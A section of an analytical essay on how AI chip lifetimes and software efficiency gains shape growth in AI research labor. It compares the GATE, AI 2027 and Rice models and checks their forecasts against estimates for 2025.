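The fast case here uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. For slower cases, research cited in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, suggests that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves every 9 to 16 months, which is a 2.5-fold or 1.7-fold improvement a year. These two rates describe training, so using them for models that do research is an assumption.

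The next table combines each rate with the stock from the plateau series. Where there are two numbers, the first is for a three-year life and the second for a six-year life.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research growth before the plateau | Year 7 | Year 9 | From year 12 | Share of yearly doublings that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 25-fold | 15 / 16-fold | 10 / 12.6-fold | 10-fold | 72% |
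| 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 3.8 / 4.0-fold | 2.5 / 3.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 50% |
| 1.7-fold | 4.2-fold | 2.6 / 2.7-fold | 1.7 / 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 36% |

With fast software progress, a chip plateau is a moderate setback, and chip lifetimes hardly matter. The six-year fleet ends up with twice the research labor of the three-year fleet, but efficiency gains of tenfold a year double research labor in less than four months. In the slowest case, doubling takes 16 months.

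If software progress is slow, chip lifetime can determine whether research effort grows enough to meet a given target. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century of progress in ten years would require 600-fold growth. If AI already does nearly all research when chip output stops growing in year 6, ten years of efficiency gains at the slow rate would multiply research labor by about 180. The remaining growth in the chip stock would raise that to about 350-fold with a three-year life and 650-fold with a six-year life, so only the longer life would reach the target. If efficiency instead grew 2.5-fold a year, it alone would multiply research labor by about 10,000 in ten years, and either lifetime would be enough.

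These calculations assume that software progress continues at the same pace after chip output levels off, which may be too optimistic, because better algorithms come partly from experiments that need chips. In AI 2027, the share of the leading company's computing power used for experiments grows from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027, while the share that runs AI researchers stops at 6% because more researchers would lack the computing power to test their ideas. Once a company's total computing power stops growing, it can give more to experiments or AI researchers only by taking it from another use.

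Companies can still make one-time gains. AI 2027 puts the share running AI researchers at 3% in 2025. Raising it to 6% would double research labor, as much as doubling chip lifetimes does at the ceiling. A leading laboratory could also take over chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they started from 20%, their combined computing power could grow fivefold with no growth in the world's stock, but after that only as fast as the stock.

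Software efficiency may also have a limit. In *GATE*, the default maximum is 10,000 times the efficiency of early 2025 (the paper's text gives 100,000), and progress slows as efficiency rises toward it. When efficiency has improved 100-fold, halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, the yearly percentage gain is half what it would otherwise be. With this limit, ten years in the slow case would improve efficiency about 53-fold instead of 180-fold, and neither chip lifetime would come near the 600-fold target. Progress that starts at tenfold a year would slow to about 3.2-fold a year in less than three years.

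Research input can't grow exponentially forever if both the working stock and its software efficiency have ceilings. The growth rate falls first, possibly years before either ceiling is near. But the software ceiling is a guess, and *GATE* lets users set it anywhere from 50 to 100 million.

### How GATE, AI 2027 and Rice retire chips

*GATE* uses the constant loss rate in a continuous form:

change in stock per year = new capacity − δ × stock, with δ = 0.3

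Because software improvements in *GATE* benefit every installed chip, the stock adjusted for software, called effective compute, grows at

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency − δ + new effective capacity ÷ existing effective compute

The software term in this equation can be strong. *GATE* starts with software efficiency growing at 70% a year, so effective compute would grow at 40% a year even if nobody bought another chip. With the default software limit, and ignoring *GATE*'s other influences on software progress, effective compute would keep growing for about 11 years. It would keep growing for about 10 years if δ matched a three-year average chip life, and about 19 years if δ matched a six-year one.

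The value of 0.3 for δ has a weak basis. *GATE* takes it from Titan, where GPUs supposedly lasted about 2.8 years before failing. But the study it cites implies a failure rate of only about 4% a year. The 2.8 years may be an average over only the GPUs that failed. *GATE* also gives obsolescence as a reason for a high rate, and 30% may be a fair allowance for failures and replacement together, but Titan's failures can't show that. If owners retire chips mainly because better ones become available, δ should fall when chip progress or supply slows, but *GATE* keeps it constant.

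Under steady 2.5-fold growth in new capacity, *GATE*'s stock would be 2% smaller with a three-year average chip life than with the default life, and 8% larger with a six-year life. If additions were constant, it would be 10% smaller with the three-year life and 80% larger with the six-year life. These comparisons hold purchases fixed, but in the full model a planner chooses how much to invest and would respond to longer-lasting chips.

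*GATE* also makes replacement expensive. In its cost formula, the price per chip rises when purchases are large relative to the existing stock, because suppliers need time to expand. The paper cites a finding that chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. With the default settings, the chips needed to keep the stock constant cost 2.5 times their ordinary price if chips last three years, and 1.6 times if they last six. An owner with three-year chips also has to buy twice as many, and so pays about 3.1 times as much in total.

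AI 2027 uses a simpler rule, that chips are usable for roughly four years. Its forecast output for 2024 through 2027 adds up to 101 million H100-equivalents, in line with the published 100 million. A three-year life would give 96 million, and a six-year life at most 105 million, since only about 2 million existed before 2023. The lifetime would matter more in the slowdown that AI 2027 expects. If chip numbers grew 1.25-fold a year after 2027 and performance per unit of chip area kept growing 1.35-fold, output would grow 1.69-fold a year. By the end of 2030, the stock would reach about 560 million with a three-year life and 656 million with a six-year life. If output instead stayed at its 2027 level of 60 million a year, the stock would level off at 180 million with a three-year life and 360 million with a six-year life.

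The third model, from Rice (2026), *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, describes an economy that invests in both AI hardware and ordinary capital. It does not model AI research. AI capacity has a half-life of about seven quarters, while ordinary capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. The half-life measures how fast AI capacity returns to its long-run level after a disturbance, so it does not mean that half of all chips fail within seven quarters. People in the model can speed up or slow down that return by changing what they buy.

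If purchases stayed constant and only retirements closed the gap between the chip stock and its steady level, a half-life of seven quarters would mean losing about a third of the stock each year, which is the rate for chips with an average life of three years. For six-year chips, the half-life would be about 15 quarters, so the stock would take about twice as long to recover from a shock or level off after a boom.

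Rice also finds that modest changes in spending can cause large swings in measured AI investment while the stock moves little. Replacement can produce this pattern. Suppose a stock of 100 chips grows by 5% a year and a third of it retires annually. Owners have to buy 38.3, of which 33.3 are replacements. If they cut purchases by 10%, the stock still grows, but by 1.2 instead of 5. If chips lasted six years instead of three, the same cut would reduce growth only to 2.8. Short-lived chips therefore make the growth of research labor more sensitive to spending once the boom is over.

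In Rice's baseline, reducing depreciation by two percentage points a quarter is worth as much to people as 0.36% more consumption. Raising the average chip life from three years to six would reduce quarterly losses by about five points, more than twice the two-point reduction.

| Model | Retirement in the model | With a three-year life | With a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | 30% of the stock a year | stock 2% smaller in fast growth, 10% smaller at the ceiling | 8% larger in fast growth, 80% larger at the ceiling |
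| AI 2027 | after roughly four years | 96 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 | up to 105 million |
| Rice | half-life of seven quarters for AI capacity | about the same, if only retirements close the gap | about 15 quarters |

### The forecasts and what happened

AI 2027 predicted 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, which falls between Epoch AI's later estimates of 16 million running and 20 million sold. But its starting figure of 8.5 million for the end of 2024 was too high, and it then underestimated growth. The stock roughly doubled during 2025 in the forecast, but tripled by Epoch AI's estimate.

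The gap is probably wider now. AI 2027 projected 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold by then would be about 53 million. Retirements would reduce that by at most a few percent, so the total depends much more on the output forecast than on the assumed chip lifetime. Spending has also run ahead of AI 2027, which projected $600 billion for AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion only in 2027.

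The cost formula in *GATE* can be compared with what happened in 2025, although the paper gives no dated forecast of the chip stock. With the default settings, tripling the stock in a year would cost more than ten times the chips' ordinary price. The stock did triple in 2025, but capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose by only about 70%. The default settings therefore overstate the cost of the recent boom, although the formula may be more accurate for a sudden expansion that suppliers haven't prepared for. The same settings would also overstate the cost of replacing short-lived chips.

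AI has not always progressed as fast as forecast, even when computing power grew. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, found that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Overall, measured progress was about 65% as fast as forecast, and AI had sped up software research less than predicted.

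At that speed, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow, and estimated that this would delay the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The estimate left out AI's own contribution to designing better chips, which could bring those dates forward.
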